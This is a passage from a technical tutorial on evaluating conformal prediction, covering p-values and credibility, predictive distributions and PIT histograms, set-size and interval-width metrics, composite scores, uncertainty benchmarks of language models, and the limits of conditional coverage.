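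A credibility of 0.4 is not worrying, because the true label often has a p-value that low. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues (2016) note in *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* that warnings about ordinary cases are rare by design. The credibility is never lower than the true label's p-value, so if the cases are exchangeable, at most 5% of them have a credibility of 0.05 or less.

Higher credibility doesn't always mean that a prediction is more likely to be correct, although Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe it that way. For example, if a score measures the distance from a typical scan of each label, a scan could have a p-value of 0.95 for "benign" and 0.90 for "malignant". Its credibility would be 0.95, even though the two labels fit almost equally well. The conformal confidence of 0.10 shows how close the labels are, so users need both numbers.

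### Common misreadings

A p-value of 0.2 for "malignant" means that two of the ten scans, counting the new one, fit their labels no better than the new scan fits "malignant". It does not mean that the tumour has a 20% chance of being malignant. Unlike probabilities, the p-values for the three labels need not add up to 1. In the example they add up to 0.7. If the model's probabilities had been 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the p-values would have been 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 1.2.

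Probabilities are easier to use in decisions than p-values, because a doctor can multiply the probability of each outcome by the harm it would do. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2018), in *From conformal to probabilistic prediction*, developed a way to convert p-values into probabilities. They had to rescale the results to add up to 1, and the conversion loses the guarantee of conformal prediction. On 2,007 images of handwritten digits, the converted probabilities had a log loss of 0.050, compared with 0.064 for a standard method. The two methods used different classifiers, so the conversion may not explain the difference. Converted probabilities need the same calibration tests as any others.

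The "95%" attached to a prediction set can also be misread. Shafer and Vovk explain that it describes the procedure before anyone has seen the data, when it would be fair to bet at odds of 19 to 1 that the set will contain the true label. Those odds may no longer be fair once the set is known. For example, a 95% procedure can produce a set with every possible label, which is certain to be right, or an empty set, which is certain to be wrong.

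Their iris experiment shows how much this can matter. They drew 1,000 random samples of 25 plants from a collection of 100 and predicted the species of one plant in each sample, with a target coverage of 92%.

| Score | Both species | One species, right | One species, wrong | Empty | Coverage | Share right when the set has one species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest plants | 795 | 164 | 32 | 9 | 96% | 84% |
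| Species average | 477 | 441 | 33 | 49 | 92% | 93% |
| Dividing band | 762 | 195 | 42 | 1 | 96% | 82% |

Every set with one species has a conformal confidence of at least 92%, but with the nearest-plants score, only 84% of those sets were right. Overall coverage was still 96%, because most sets contained both species and so could not be wrong. A user who reads a conformal confidence of 92% as the chance that the label is right would therefore put the risk of error at 8%, half the observed 16%.

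### Testing p-values at every level

An evaluator tests prediction intervals by measuring their coverage at the chosen level. P-values have no chosen level, so she tests all levels together by calculating the p-value of the true label for each test case. If the method works, these p-values are uniformly distributed, so about 5% are at most 0.05, about 20% are at most 0.2, and so on.

The reason is the same as for coverage. With nine calibration cases, the true label's score is equally likely to have any of ten ranks, so its p-value is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. A prediction set misses the true label exactly when that label's p-value is at most α. The share of true-label p-values at or below α is therefore the share of misses at that error level, and a plot of this share against α should follow the diagonal. The p-values of wrong labels don't need to be uniform and should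 be as low as possible.

Tied scores make p-values too large and coverage too high. Shafer and Vovk give this as the reason why two of the scores in their experiment reached 96% instead of 92%. Vovk, Nouretdinov and colleagues remove the effect with a random number τ between 0 and 1:

p-value = (number of higher scores + τ × number of equal scores) / (n + 1),

where the new case counts as one of the equal scores. For "benign" in the example, this gives (3 + τ)/10, a random value between 0.3 and 0.4. The true label's p-value is then exactly uniform, but two runs on the same scan can give slightly different answers.

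Standard tests of uniformity also assume that the p-values are independent. *On-line predictive linear regression* proves that they are independent if the program receives each outcome and adds that case to its past data before making the next prediction. The p-values are not independent when the calibration set is fixed, because all test cases share its scores, so these tests can indicate a problem where there is none.

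### Predictive distributions for numerical outcomes

Tudor, Kurowicka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieving predictive densities from conformal predictive distributions* that a prediction interval does not show which of the values inside it are more plausible. A predictive distribution shows this by giving, for every value y, the probability that the outcome will be at most y. Conformal prediction can produce such a distribution by working at all error levels at once.

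For this, the program needs to know the direction of each calibration error. Suppose the nine errors, calculated as true diameter minus predicted diameter, were −4.0, −2.4, −1.5, −0.7, 0.4, 1.1, 1.9, 3.0 and 5.2 mm. Adding them to a new prediction of 18 mm gives

14.0, 15.6, 16.5, 17.3, 18.4, 19.1, 19.9, 21.0 and 23.2 mm.

These values divide the possible diameters into ten ranges, and the new tumour has a 10% probability of being in each. The probability that it is larger than 21 mm is therefore 20%. A surgeon who operates on tumours larger than 21 mm can use that figure directly, but could not get it from the interval of 14 to 22 mm. Like coverage, the 20% is an average over many tumours and calibration sets, not a guarantee for tumours of this kind.

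The sizes of the errors alone would not have been enough. They give an 80% interval from 14 to 22 mm and a 90% interval from 12.8 to 23.2 mm, so about 10% of outcomes should fall inside the wider interval but outside the narrower one. The intervals do not show how many of those tumours will measure 12.8 to 14 mm and how many 22 to 23.2 mm. *Flow-Based Conformal Predictive Distributions* (2026) makes the general point that many distributions are compatible with the same conformal sets.

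Conformal distributions give little information about extreme outcomes. In the example, the highest range starts at 23.2 mm and has no upper end, so the distribution gives no separate probabilities for 25 mm and 50 mm. With 999 calibration cases, the highest range would contain only 0.1% of the probability, but it would still have no upper end. Tudor and colleagues developed corrections for this, because users in fields such as finance often care most about extreme losses.

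An evaluator can test predictive distributions of any kind with the probability integral transform (PIT). The PIT value for each test case is the probability that the model gave to values up to the actual outcome. For example, if the model predicted a normal distribution with a mean of 18 mm and a standard deviation of 2 mm for a tumour that measured 20 mm, the PIT value is 0.84. If the predicted distributions are correct, the PIT values are uniformly distributed and their histogram is flat. *Forecasting* (2020) describes how to interpret other histogram shapes. The percentages below are for normally distributed outcomes.

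| Predicted distribution | PIT values below 0.1 | PIT values above 0.9 | Shape of the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 10% | flat |
| Standard deviation half as large as it should be | 26% | 26% | high at both ends |
| Standard deviation twice as large as it should be | 0.5% | 0.5% | high in the middle |
| Mean one standard deviation too low | 1% | 39% | rises to the right |

For counts, such as the number of new tumours, even correct predictions give an uneven histogram. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) recommends a randomised version of the PIT. If the model predicts a 70% chance of no new tumours and none appear, the program draws the PIT value at random between 0 and 0.7.

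A flat histogram doesn't prove that the predictions are informative. *Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) points out that a forecaster who always states the long-term distribution of the weather can also produce a flat histogram. Errors can also cancel out. Suppose tumours at one hospital always turn out larger than the predicted median, so their PIT values all lie above 0.5, while tumours at another always turn out smaller, so their PIT values all lie below 0.5. The combined histogram can still be perfectly flat.

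### Reporting coverage with a p-value or an interval

An evaluator who has measured coverage can similarly report either a p-value for the hypothesis that the true coverage equals the target or a confidence interval for the true coverage. Suppose the measured coverage is 0.88 and the target is 0.90.

| Test cases | p-value | 95% confidence interval for the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.35 | 0.835 to 0.925 |
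| 20,000 | about 4 × 10⁻²¹ | 0.875 to 0.885 |

The p-value comes from dividing the shortfall of 0.02 by its standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1/n). The result is 0.94 with 200 cases, which is well within the range of chance, and 9.4 with 20,000 cases, which is far outside it.

The measured shortfall is the same in both rows, but the p-values could lead readers to opposite conclusions. With 200 cases, the interval shows that the true coverage could be as low as 0.835, which would mean 65% more misses than the user allowed. If an evaluator reported only that the coverage does not differ significantly from the target, readers might take this as proof that the method works. With 20,000 cases, the interval shows that the shortfall is between 1.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Readers who saw only the tiny p-value might assume a serious failure, but whether a shortfall of that size is serious depends on how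 much harm a miss does.

The hypothesis these p-values test is also of little interest. Coverage varies between calibration sets, so a large enough test will reject the hypothesis even when the method works as designed. With 1,000 calibration cases and 20,000 test cases, allowing for this variation raises the p-value from 4 × 10⁻²¹ to about 0.04.

A better approach is to decide before the test how large a shortfall would be acceptable. If a hospital can accept a coverage of 0.87, the result from 20,000 cases is good enough, because the whole interval lies above 0.87. The interval from 200 cases includes 0.87, so the hospital needs more data. It takes about 3,500 test cases to measure a coverage near 0.90 to within one percentage point.

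### The Hosmer-Lemeshow test

Medical researchers have had the same problem with the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, a significance test for the calibration of stated probabilities. The evaluator sorts the cases into groups by stated risk, often ten, and calculates

H = Σ (observed events − expected events)² / (n_g × p_g × (1 − p_g)),

where n_g is the number of cases in group g, p_g is their average stated risk, and the expected number of events is n_g × p_g. She then compares H with a chi-square distribution to get a p-value. A small p-value is evidence that the stated risks are wrong.

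Suppose a model predicts risks of 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, each for a tenth of the patients, and the observed frequency is 2 percentage points higher in every group. With 1,000 patients, H is 3.4 and the p-value is 0.97, so the model appears very well calibrated. With 100,000 patients, H is 341 and the p-value is practically zero. H would be the same if the observed frequencies were 2 points lower, because the formula squares the differences.

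Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated for several reasons. Researchers can wrongly claim good calibration after a non-significant result in a small study, and a significant result in a very large study may reflect a trivial error. Neither H nor its p-value shows how large the error is or whether the risks are too high or too low. A confidence interval shows both. ADNEX's ratio of observed to expected malignant tumours was 1.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.17 to 1.29.

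Tests of PIT histograms have the same weakness. *Two-stage residual learning for calibrated uncertainty in solar irradiance forecasts* (2026) divides the PIT values into 1,000 bins and uses a chi-square test to check whether the histogram is flat. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* warns that formal tests of uniformity are too strict in practice, because they penalise slight deviations so heavily that models become hard to compare. It adds that forecasts made on the same date may have related errors, which can violate the tests' assumptions. The histogram itself is more helpful because its shape shows what is wrong with the predictions.

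### When a p-value is the better choice

P-values work well for flagging unusual inputs. Suppose a hospital has 999 ordinary scans and a score that measures how strange each one is. If only two of them are at least as strange as a new scan, the new scan's p-value is 3/1,000, counting the new scan itself. If the hospital sends every scan with a p-value of 0.01 or less to a radiologist, it will flag at most about 1% of ordinary scans. The hypothesis that a scan is ordinary may well be true, and the hospital only has to decide whether a radiologist should look at the scan.

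The p-value is still not the probability that the scan is ordinary. Most of the flagged scans may be false alarms, as in screening for a rare disease. This may be acceptable if a radiologist can dismiss each one in a few seconds.

A series of p-values can also show that conditions have changed. Suppose a hospital adds each scan to its calibration set once the diagnosis is known, and 20 of the last 100 true labels had p-values of 0.05 or less. The expected number is 5, with a standard deviation of 2.2, so the excess is very unlikely to be due to chance. The hospital should investigate the cause and estimate the current coverage, with a confidence interval, to see how far it has fallen.

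## Measuring how informative a set or interval is: size and width

Prediction sets and intervals can reach their coverage target and still be too large to be useful. If two methods have the same coverage, the one with smaller sets or narrower intervals is more informative.

Evaluators should compare sizes only between methods with the same coverage, because any method can produce smaller sets if it is allowed to miss more often. For a normally distributed outcome with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the 90% interval is 6.6 mm wide and the 80% interval is 5.1 mm wide. The 80% interval is 22% narrower, but it misses twice as often and the model is no better. If the measured coverage of two methods differs by more than chance, the evaluator can adjust one method's error level on separate cases until the coverages match, and then compare sizes.

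### Set size, single-label sets and false labels

Three simple measures describe the sets from a test of n cases:

- Mean set size = total number of labels in all sets / n
- Share of single-label sets = number of sets with exactly one label / n
- False labels per set = total number of wrong labels in all sets / n

Researchers mostly compare conformal methods by mean set size, according to *On the Expected Size of Conformal Prediction Sets* (2023). But methods with the same mean can produce very different sets. Suppose methods P and Q each produce sets for 100 scans, and each scan has three possible labels.

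| | Method P | Method Q |
|---|---|---|
| Sets with one label | 60 | 20 |
| Sets with two labels | 0 | 80 |
| Sets with three labels | 40 | 0 |
| Coverage | 90% | 90% |
| Mean set size | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Share of single-label sets | 60% | 20% |
| False labels per set | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The mean number of false labels per set equals the mean set size minus the coverage, here 1.8 − 0.9 = 0.9. At equal coverage, methods therefore rank in the same order by false labels as by set size.

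Method P gives a doctor one diagnosis for 60 patients and no help with the other 40, while Method Q rules out at least one diagnosis for every patient. Method P's single labels are also less reliable than its coverage suggests. Its three-label sets always include the correct diagnosis, so all ten misses are among the 60 single-label sets, one in six of which is wrong.

Mean set size depends on the number of possible labels. With K labels and a coverage of exactly 90%, a model that scores labels at random has a mean size of 0.9 × K, which is 2.7 for three labels and 9 for ten. The smallest possible mean is 0.9, for a method that gives only the correct label in 90% of cases and an empty set in the rest. A mean size of 2.5 is therefore poor if there are three possible labels and good if there are ten.

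### Ten efficiency criteria

In a 2016 paper on conformal prediction, Vovk and colleagues compare ten criteria of efficiency, their term for how small the sets or p-values are. Five depend on a chosen error level, and the other five are counterparts that use p-values instead. The table applies them to the scan from the previous section, assuming the tumour is malignant. The scan's p-values were 0.4 for benign, 0.2 for malignant and 0.1 for infection, so at an error level of 0.05 its set contains all three labels.

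| At a chosen error level | Value | From the p-values | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: number of labels | 3 | S: sum of all p-values | 0.7 |
| M: more than one label? | yes | U: second-largest p-value | 0.2 |
| E: number of labels beyond one | 2 | F: sum of all p-values except the largest | 0.3 |
| OM: any false label? | yes | OU: largest p-value of a false label | 0.4 |
| OE: number of false labels | 2 | OF: sum of the p-values of false labels | 0.5 |

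The evaluator averages each criterion's values over the test cases, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower averages are better. N is the average set size, and OE is the average number of false labels per set. U is 1 minus the conformal confidence. The criteria whose names start with O, for "observed", require the true label. When there are only two possible labels, some of the criteria coincide, leaving six distinct ones.

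Each p-value criterion is the average of its counterpart over all error levels from 0 to 1. The scan's set has three labels at error levels below 0.1, two from 0.1 to 0.2, one from 0.2 to 0.4 and none above that. Its average size is 3 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.2 = 0.7, which equals the sum of the labels' p-values. Averaging removes the need to choose an error level, but it gives most of the weight to error levels that few users would accept. For a hospital that will only use 95% sets, the mean size of those sets is more informative.

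### Which criteria reward true probabilities

Vovk and colleagues looked for criteria that reward true probabilities, as proper scoring rules do. They assumed the true probability of every label is known and asked which way of ranking the labels gives the best value on each criterion.

For N, S, OE and OF, the best method ranks labels by their true probability. Take mean set size, for example. Leaving out a label makes the set one label smaller, but causes a miss whenever that label is the true one. Leaving out the least probable labels first therefore gives the smallest mean set size for a fixed share of misses.

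The other six criteria lack this property when there are more than two labels. For M, U, OM and OU, Vovk and colleagues show this with a single kind of case whose three labels, 1, 2 and 3, have true probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Showing it for E and F requires a different example, with two kinds of case, because ranking by probability is best on both criteria in the first. The table compares three methods at an error level of 0.2, each with coverage of exactly 80%.

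| Method | Sets | Mean size | More than one label (M) | Any false label (OM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank by probability | {2, 3} always | 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Separate only the top label from the rest | {3} in 40% of cases, all three labels in 60% | 2.2 | 60% | 80% |
| Treat all labels alike | all three labels in 80% of cases, empty in 20% | 2.4 | 80% | 80% |

Ranking by probability gives the smallest mean size but the worst values of M and OM. The method with the best value of M ignores the difference between labels 1 and 2 and decides at random whether to include both. Even the method that treats all labels alike has a better value of OM than ranking by probability, although its sets contain no information about the case.

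Vovk and colleagues avoid calling the six criteria "improper" because some of them may still be useful. Wang, Sun and Dobriban (2025) argue for M in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction*, because a set with two or more labels may need human review, which can be a far greater burden than one extra label. If a radiologist has to examine every scan with more than one label, she examines all of the scans in the example when labels are ranked by probability, and 60% of them when only the top label is separated.

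Their method gives each set a penalty of 1 if it has more than one label, plus a fixed penalty λ for every label. It looks for the sets with the lowest total penalty that reach the coverage target. With λ = 1 and the probabilities above, expanding {3} to {2, 3} adds a penalty of 2 and gains 0.3 in coverage, which is 6.7 per unit of coverage. Expanding {3} to all three labels adds 3 and gains 0.5, which is 6 per unit, so the method skips the two-label set. In tests on images and multiple-choice questions, Wang and colleagues increased the share of single-label sets, sometimes by more than 20%, with little effect on mean size.

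The better criterion depends on how the sets are used. M suits a hospital that acts automatically on single labels and sends everything else to a radiologist, provided it also checks how often the single labels are wrong, which is half the time in the example. Mean size suits a doctor who must order a test for each diagnosis in the set.

### Interval width and how to game it

For intervals, the counterpart of mean set size is mean width, the average distance between the lower and upper ends. Min, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* that a useless change can reduce mean width without lowering coverage.

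Suppose 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5 years. One doctor, Alice, tells every patient "0 to 4 years". Another, Bob, tells a random 75% of patients "0 to 5 years" and the rest "0 to 0 years". Both have a coverage of 60%, because 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.60. Bob's mean width is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75 years, less than Alice's 4, although he tells a quarter of his patients that they will recover immediately.

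The trick works when intervals need little extra width to cover more cases. In a simulation by Min and colleagues, the errors fell into two separate clusters, so an interval had to span both to reach 90% coverage and could then cover a few more cases with hardly any widening. Giving 4% of cases an interval of zero width reduced the mean width from 22.89 to 22.61, with coverage at about 91% before and after. With normally distributed errors, the same trick would increase the mean width by about 9%.

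Min and colleagues propose that evaluators also measure how much the interval for the same case varies between runs. This would expose Bob, who might give the same patient two different answers, but not a doctor who said "0 to 0 years" to every patient with a file number divisible by four. A histogram of the widths would reveal both.

### The interval score

The interval score combines width and misses in a single number. The statistician Robert Winkler described it in 1972, and MAPIE's *Metrics for Conformal Prediction*, part of the documentation for a Python library, includes it among the standard measures. For one case,

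interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the outcome to the nearest end of the interval, if the outcome lies outside.

Lower is better. With α = 0.1, each unit of distance costs 20 points. Suppose the outcome is 23.

| Interval | Width | Distance of the miss | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 20 | 10 | 3 | 10 + 20 × 3 = 70 |
| 5 to 25 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

If the outcome had been 15, the narrow interval would have scored 10 and the wide one 20. The narrow interval always adds 10 fewer points for width, but a miss by 3 adds a penalty of 60, so it has the better average only if such misses occur in fewer than one case in six.

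The factor 2/α makes the score proper for the two ends of the interval. Raising the upper end by a small amount d adds d to the width, but reduces the penalty by (2/α) × d when the outcome lies above the interval. These changes cancel on average when the probability of an outcome above the interval is α/2. The same holds for the lower end, so with α = 0.1 the best interval has 5% of outcomes below it and 5% above it.

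Because the score penalizes misses, evaluators can use it to compare methods with different coverage. They can also use it to detect Bob's trick. His target coverage is 60%, so α is 0.4 and each year between the interval and a recovery time outside it adds 5 points. For a patient who recovers after 3 years, Alice scores 4 and Bob scores 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 = 7.5 on average. Alice does better for every patient who takes more than about ten weeks to recover.

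The interval score and mean width can rank two methods differently even when both have the coverage they claim. Suppose recovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one year, so short times are the most common. The narrowest interval with 90% coverage runs from 0 to 2.30 years. The interval that leaves 5% on each side runs from 0.05 to 3.00 years. It is 28% wider but has a better (lower) expected score, 3.97 compared with 4.30. The narrow interval scores worse because it misses only patients with long recoveries, some of them far beyond 2.30 years. If a miss by a day is as bad as a miss by a year, coverage and mean width describe the intervals better than the score does.

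### LAC and APS

The size of conformal sets also depends on the score function, the formula for how badly a label fits. Benchmarks of language models commonly use two:

- LAC (least ambiguous set-valued classifier) = 1 − probability of the label
- APS (adaptive prediction sets) = sum of the probabilities of all labels that are at least as probable as this one, including the label itself

Earlier sections used the LAC score for the scans. LAC gives the smallest sets on average if the probabilities are right, since it ranks labels by probability. But its sets may leave out the true label too often on hard cases, which APS is meant to correct. For probabilities of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, the APS scores are the running totals 0.60, 0.95 and 1.00.

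This form of APS has an odd side effect. Suppose 100 calibration scans have the probabilities below, the target is 90%, and new scans follow the same pattern. If we ignore the small correction for the new case, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, which is 0.50 for LAC and 0.98 for APS.

| Scans | Probabilities | How often each label is true | LAC set | APS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.998, 0.001, 0.001 | 6, 0, 0 | one label | empty |
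| 74 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 74, 0, 0 | one label | one label |
| 20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 10, 6, 4 | one label | two labels |

Both score functions reach 90% coverage, with a mean size of 1.00 for LAC and 1.14 for APS. LAC misses half of the 20 doubtful scans, whereas APS misses four. But APS returns empty sets for the six scans with the most confident predictions, because 0.998 is above the threshold. If the developer replaces each empty set with the most probable label, APS coverage rises to 96% and its mean size to 1.20. The two methods then have different coverage, so comparing their sizes is unfair. Replacing empty sets can raise APS coverage more for models that are more often very confident and right.

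### Does set size add to accuracy?

Set size can differ between equally accurate models. Models A, B and C from the earlier sections all label 90 of 100 scans correctly. At exactly 98% coverage, with ties broken at random, the mean set size is 1.8 for models A and B and 1.2 for model C. Model C's sets contain two labels only for its 20 doubtful scans. Models A and B have the same mean set size even though model B is badly overconfident, because conformal prediction corrects for this. Set size therefore measures both a model's accuracy and how well it separates easy cases from hard ones, but not its calibration.

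*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024), an early study of language models, suggested that accuracy and set size often favour different models. It tested nine series of open models, all now far behind the best, on five tasks with 10,000 multiple-choice questions each. It used half of the questions for calibration, set a target of 90% and averaged the set sizes over LAC and APS. It also added two options to every question, "I don't know" and "None of the above", which were never correct. The table shows the four pairs highlighted in the paper in which the more accurate model, listed first, had larger sets.

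| Task and models | Accuracy | Mean size, as reported | LAC only | APS only | Without the added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering: Qwen-7B, Llama-2-7B | 55.2%, 45.6% | 3.26, 3.20 | 2.82, 3.05 | 3.70, 3.35 | 2.78, 3.45 |
| Commonsense inference: Qwen-14B, Yi-6B | 91.0%, 76.5% | 2.02, 1.88 | 1.01, 1.53 | 3.03, 2.22 | 1.54, 1.77 |
| Choosing a reply in a dialogue: InternLM-7B, MPT-7B | 43.7%, 24.4% | 3.63, 3.59 | 3.54, 3.62 | 3.71, 3.55 | 3.13, 3.75 |
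| Choosing a summary: InternLM-7B, Falcon-7B | 34.4%, 24.7% | 4.47, 3.92 | 4.43, 3.93 | 4.51, 3.91 | 3.69, 3.77 |

With LAC alone, the more accurate model has the smaller sets in three of the four pairs, so the conflict in those pairs comes entirely from APS. On commonsense inference, coverage under APS was 99.2% for Qwen-14B and 94.9% for Yi-6B, both well above the target. Ye and colleagues replaced empty sets with the most probable option, which probably explains much of the excess. Qwen-14B's larger sets may therefore reflect its higher coverage rather than greater uncertainty. The same may be true of the question-answering pair, where coverage under APS was 95.0% and 92.3%.

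In the other two pairs, coverage was almost equal and the added options matter more. Only four options could be correct, but InternLM-7B's sets for the summaries had 4.47 options on average, so many of the sets must have included "I don't know" or "None of the above". A model that gives some probability to "I don't know" when it is unsure gets a larger set as a result. Removing the added options reverses all four highlighted pairs, although Ye and colleagues consider these options harmless because most set sizes changed little without them.

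Some smaller conflicts between accuracy and set size remain without the added options. On question answering, for example, Mistral-7B was more accurate than Yi-6B (60.4% vs. 57.6%) but had slightly larger sets (2.48 vs. 2.41). Overall, though, more accurate models generally had smaller sets. Across the 11 models in the main comparison, the correlation between average accuracy and average set size, as originally reported, is about −0.96.

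Set size was more informative about individual questions. InternLM-7B's top answer to general-knowledge questions was right 80% of the time when the LAC set contained one option and 13% when the set contained all six.

For models that also process images, *The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of about −0.75 between accuracy and set size, based on tests of 18 models on six datasets. The exceptions again involve APS. For example, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B was more accurate than the 3B version (55.5% vs. 43.0%) and had smaller LAC sets (3.6 vs. 4.0). Its APS sets were larger (4.6 vs. 4.4), but their coverage was also higher (95.3% vs. 93.4%).

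Azad and colleagues conclude that more accurate models also estimate their own uncertainty better. The correlation between accuracy and set size can't establish this, because a more accurate model would usually have smaller sets even if its confidence were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their additional results for closed models are also doubtful, because GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 each have identical accuracy, coverage and set sizes on all six datasets, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

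*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods that retrieve documents for a language model before it answers, gives better evidence that set size adds information beyond accuracy. More accurate methods tended to have smaller sets, with a correlation of −0.76 between accuracy and set size. The main exception was REPLUG, which processes each document separately and then combines the resulting probabilities. On one set of general questions, REPLUG and another method, RAPTOR, were both right 67% of the time, with coverage of 90% and 91%, but REPLUG's sets averaged 3.72 options and RAPTOR's averaged 2.32. The small difference in coverage is unlikely to explain such a large difference in size, although the sizes are again averages over LAC and APS.

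Nguyen and colleagues also tested noisy retrieval by adding ten irrelevant documents to the ten that each method had retrieved. On two of three datasets, most methods became both less accurate and less certain, with larger sets. This is the usual link between accuracy and certainty, although they write that it does not hold when retrieval is noisy.

### Composite scores

Some researchers combine accuracy and set size in one number. Ye and colleagues propose uncertainty-aware accuracy:

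UAcc = accuracy × √K / mean set size,

where K is the number of options. Higher is better. The formula treats an accuracy of 60% with a mean size of 2 as equal to an accuracy of 90% with a mean size of 3, but few users would consider these equally good.

More seriously, UAcc leaves out coverage. Suppose a model is right on 50% of six-option questions and needs three options per set to reach 90% coverage. Its UAcc is 0.5 × 2.45 / 3 = 0.41. If it returned only its top answer, its coverage would fall to 50% and its UAcc would triple to 1.22.

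This problem affects a comparison in *Beyond the Score* (Karim, Wang and Yuan, 2025), which used language models to grade essays. On the Cambridge-FCE essays, Llama-3 8B had a UAcc of 0.87 and Qwen-2.5 3B had 0.74, although their accuracy was almost the same (66% and 65%). Llama's UAcc was higher because its sets were smaller, averaging 1.74 grades compared with 2.30. But its coverage was 88% and Qwen's was 95%, so its sets missed the true grade more than twice as often. With only 373 test essays, some of the difference in coverage may be due to chance.

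Karim and colleagues use the name UAcc for a different formula, accuracy × √(K / mean set size), so their values are not comparable with those of Ye and colleagues. On another set of essays, Llama-2 7B had a UAcc of 1.08 and Qwen had 0.88, from which they infer that nearly 20% fewer essays would need a manual check with Llama-2 7B. But the number of checks depends on how many sets contain more than one grade, which neither UAcc nor mean set size measures.

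For intervals, MAPIE lists a composite that does include coverage, the coverage width-based criterion:

CWC = (1 − mean width) × exp(−η × (coverage − target)²).

A higher score is better. The evaluator first has to scale the widths, for example as a share of the range of outcomes, and choose η, which sets the penalty for coverage that differs from the target. Suppose the target is 90%, and one method has 90% coverage and a mean width of 0.30, while another has 80% coverage and a mean width of 0.25. The second method misses twice as often, but it scores better than the first if η is below about 7. The criterion also penalises coverage above the target as heavily as coverage below it, although a miss usually does more harm than a slightly wide interval.

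Evaluators can avoid these problems by reporting accuracy, coverage and size separately for each score function. Readers can then check whether the coverages match before they compare the sizes.

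## Checking that coverage holds across different kinds of case

Suppose a classifier returns one-label sets for a quarter of cases and five-label sets for the rest. The one-label sets are right 60% of the time, and the five-label sets always contain the true label. Coverage is then

0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 1.00 = 0.90,

which meets a 90% target. But the one-label sets look the most certain, and a user who acts on them will be wrong 40% of the time. De Melo Costa, Popineau and colleagues (2026), in *High Performance, Low Reliability*, use a similar example to explain why average coverage is not enough.

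Intervals can fail in the same way. Suppose a model's errors have a standard deviation of 1 mm for half of all tumours and 3 mm for the other half. If every interval extends 3.84 mm either side of the prediction, average coverage is 90%. But the intervals cover more than 99.9% of the first group, where they are over twice as wide as 90% coverage requires, and only 80% of the second.

Conditional coverage is coverage among cases of a given kind. The kind can be broad, such as women over 60, or as narrow as one exact combination of features. In its strictest form, conditional coverage requires

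P(the set contains the outcome, given features x) ≥ 1 − α for every x.

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average across all cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions have 95% coverage overall but are wrong for every patient under 25. This can happen if those patients make up no more than 5% of all patients.

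### Why no method can guarantee coverage for everyone

A method that makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee coverage for every combination of features only by giving useless prediction sets. Barber and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Vovk and to Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman.

To see why, suppose a method uses 1,000 labelled scans from any population and guarantees 90% coverage for every possible scan. The features include continuous measurements, so no two scans are exactly alike. We can then take one population, one scan and one label, say "infection", and imagine a second population that differs only in that the chosen scan and its nearest neighbours, together one scan in a million, all have that label.

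The chance that any of the 1,000 labelled scans comes from this neighbourhood is at most 0.1%, so the method can almost never distinguish the two populations. In the second population, it must include "infection" in the chosen scan's set at least 90% of the time. It must therefore include "infection" at least 89.9% of the time in the first population too, even if such scans are clearly benign there. Making the neighbourhood smaller brings this figure as close to 90% as we like.

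The same argument applies to every label, so each one must be in the set with a probability of at least 1 − α, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show. With three labels and a 90% target, the sets then contain at least 2.7 labels on average, no fewer than those of a program that ignores the scan. For numerical outcomes, the average interval length is infinite.

Assumptions can rule out such isolated exceptions. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the textbook interval for linear regression has exact coverage at every x, but this assumes that the average outcome is a linear function of the features and that the errors are normally distributed with equal spread. If those assumptions don't hold, the coverage can be wrong. The impossibility result also doesn't apply to features that divide people into a few large groups, such as blood type, because each group provides enough cases to calibrate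 on.

A weaker guarantee is almost as impractical. Suppose a hospital wants 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of its patients, however the group is defined. It could use intervals with 99.5% average coverage. Even if all the misses fell in one group containing 10% of patients, the intervals would miss only 0.5%/10% = 5% of that group. For normally distributed outcomes, these intervals are 43% wider than ordinary 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions. The hospital can get a useful guarantee if it limits the groups in advance, for example to patients who resemble each other.

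### Calibration within subgroups

Stated probabilities can also be right on average but wrong for particular groups. Model A from the earlier sections is calibrated overall at a confidence of 0.90, but it classifies 97.5% of the clear scans correctly and only 60% of the doubtful ones.

An evaluator can check calibration within each group by drawing a reliability diagram or by comparing the expected and observed numbers of events. Suppose a model gives 1,000 patients a 20% risk of falling ill, and 200 of them do. If 50 of the 500 younger patients and 150 of the 500 older ones fell ill, the observed rates were 10% and 30%. The model's prediction was then twice the observed rate for the younger group and two-thirds of it for the older group.

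Finer groups soon have too few cases to measure coverage precisely. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 combinations, so a test set of 10,000 patients has an average of about ten per combination. With ten patients, the 95% error bar on an observed frequency of 80% is about 25 percentage points either way.

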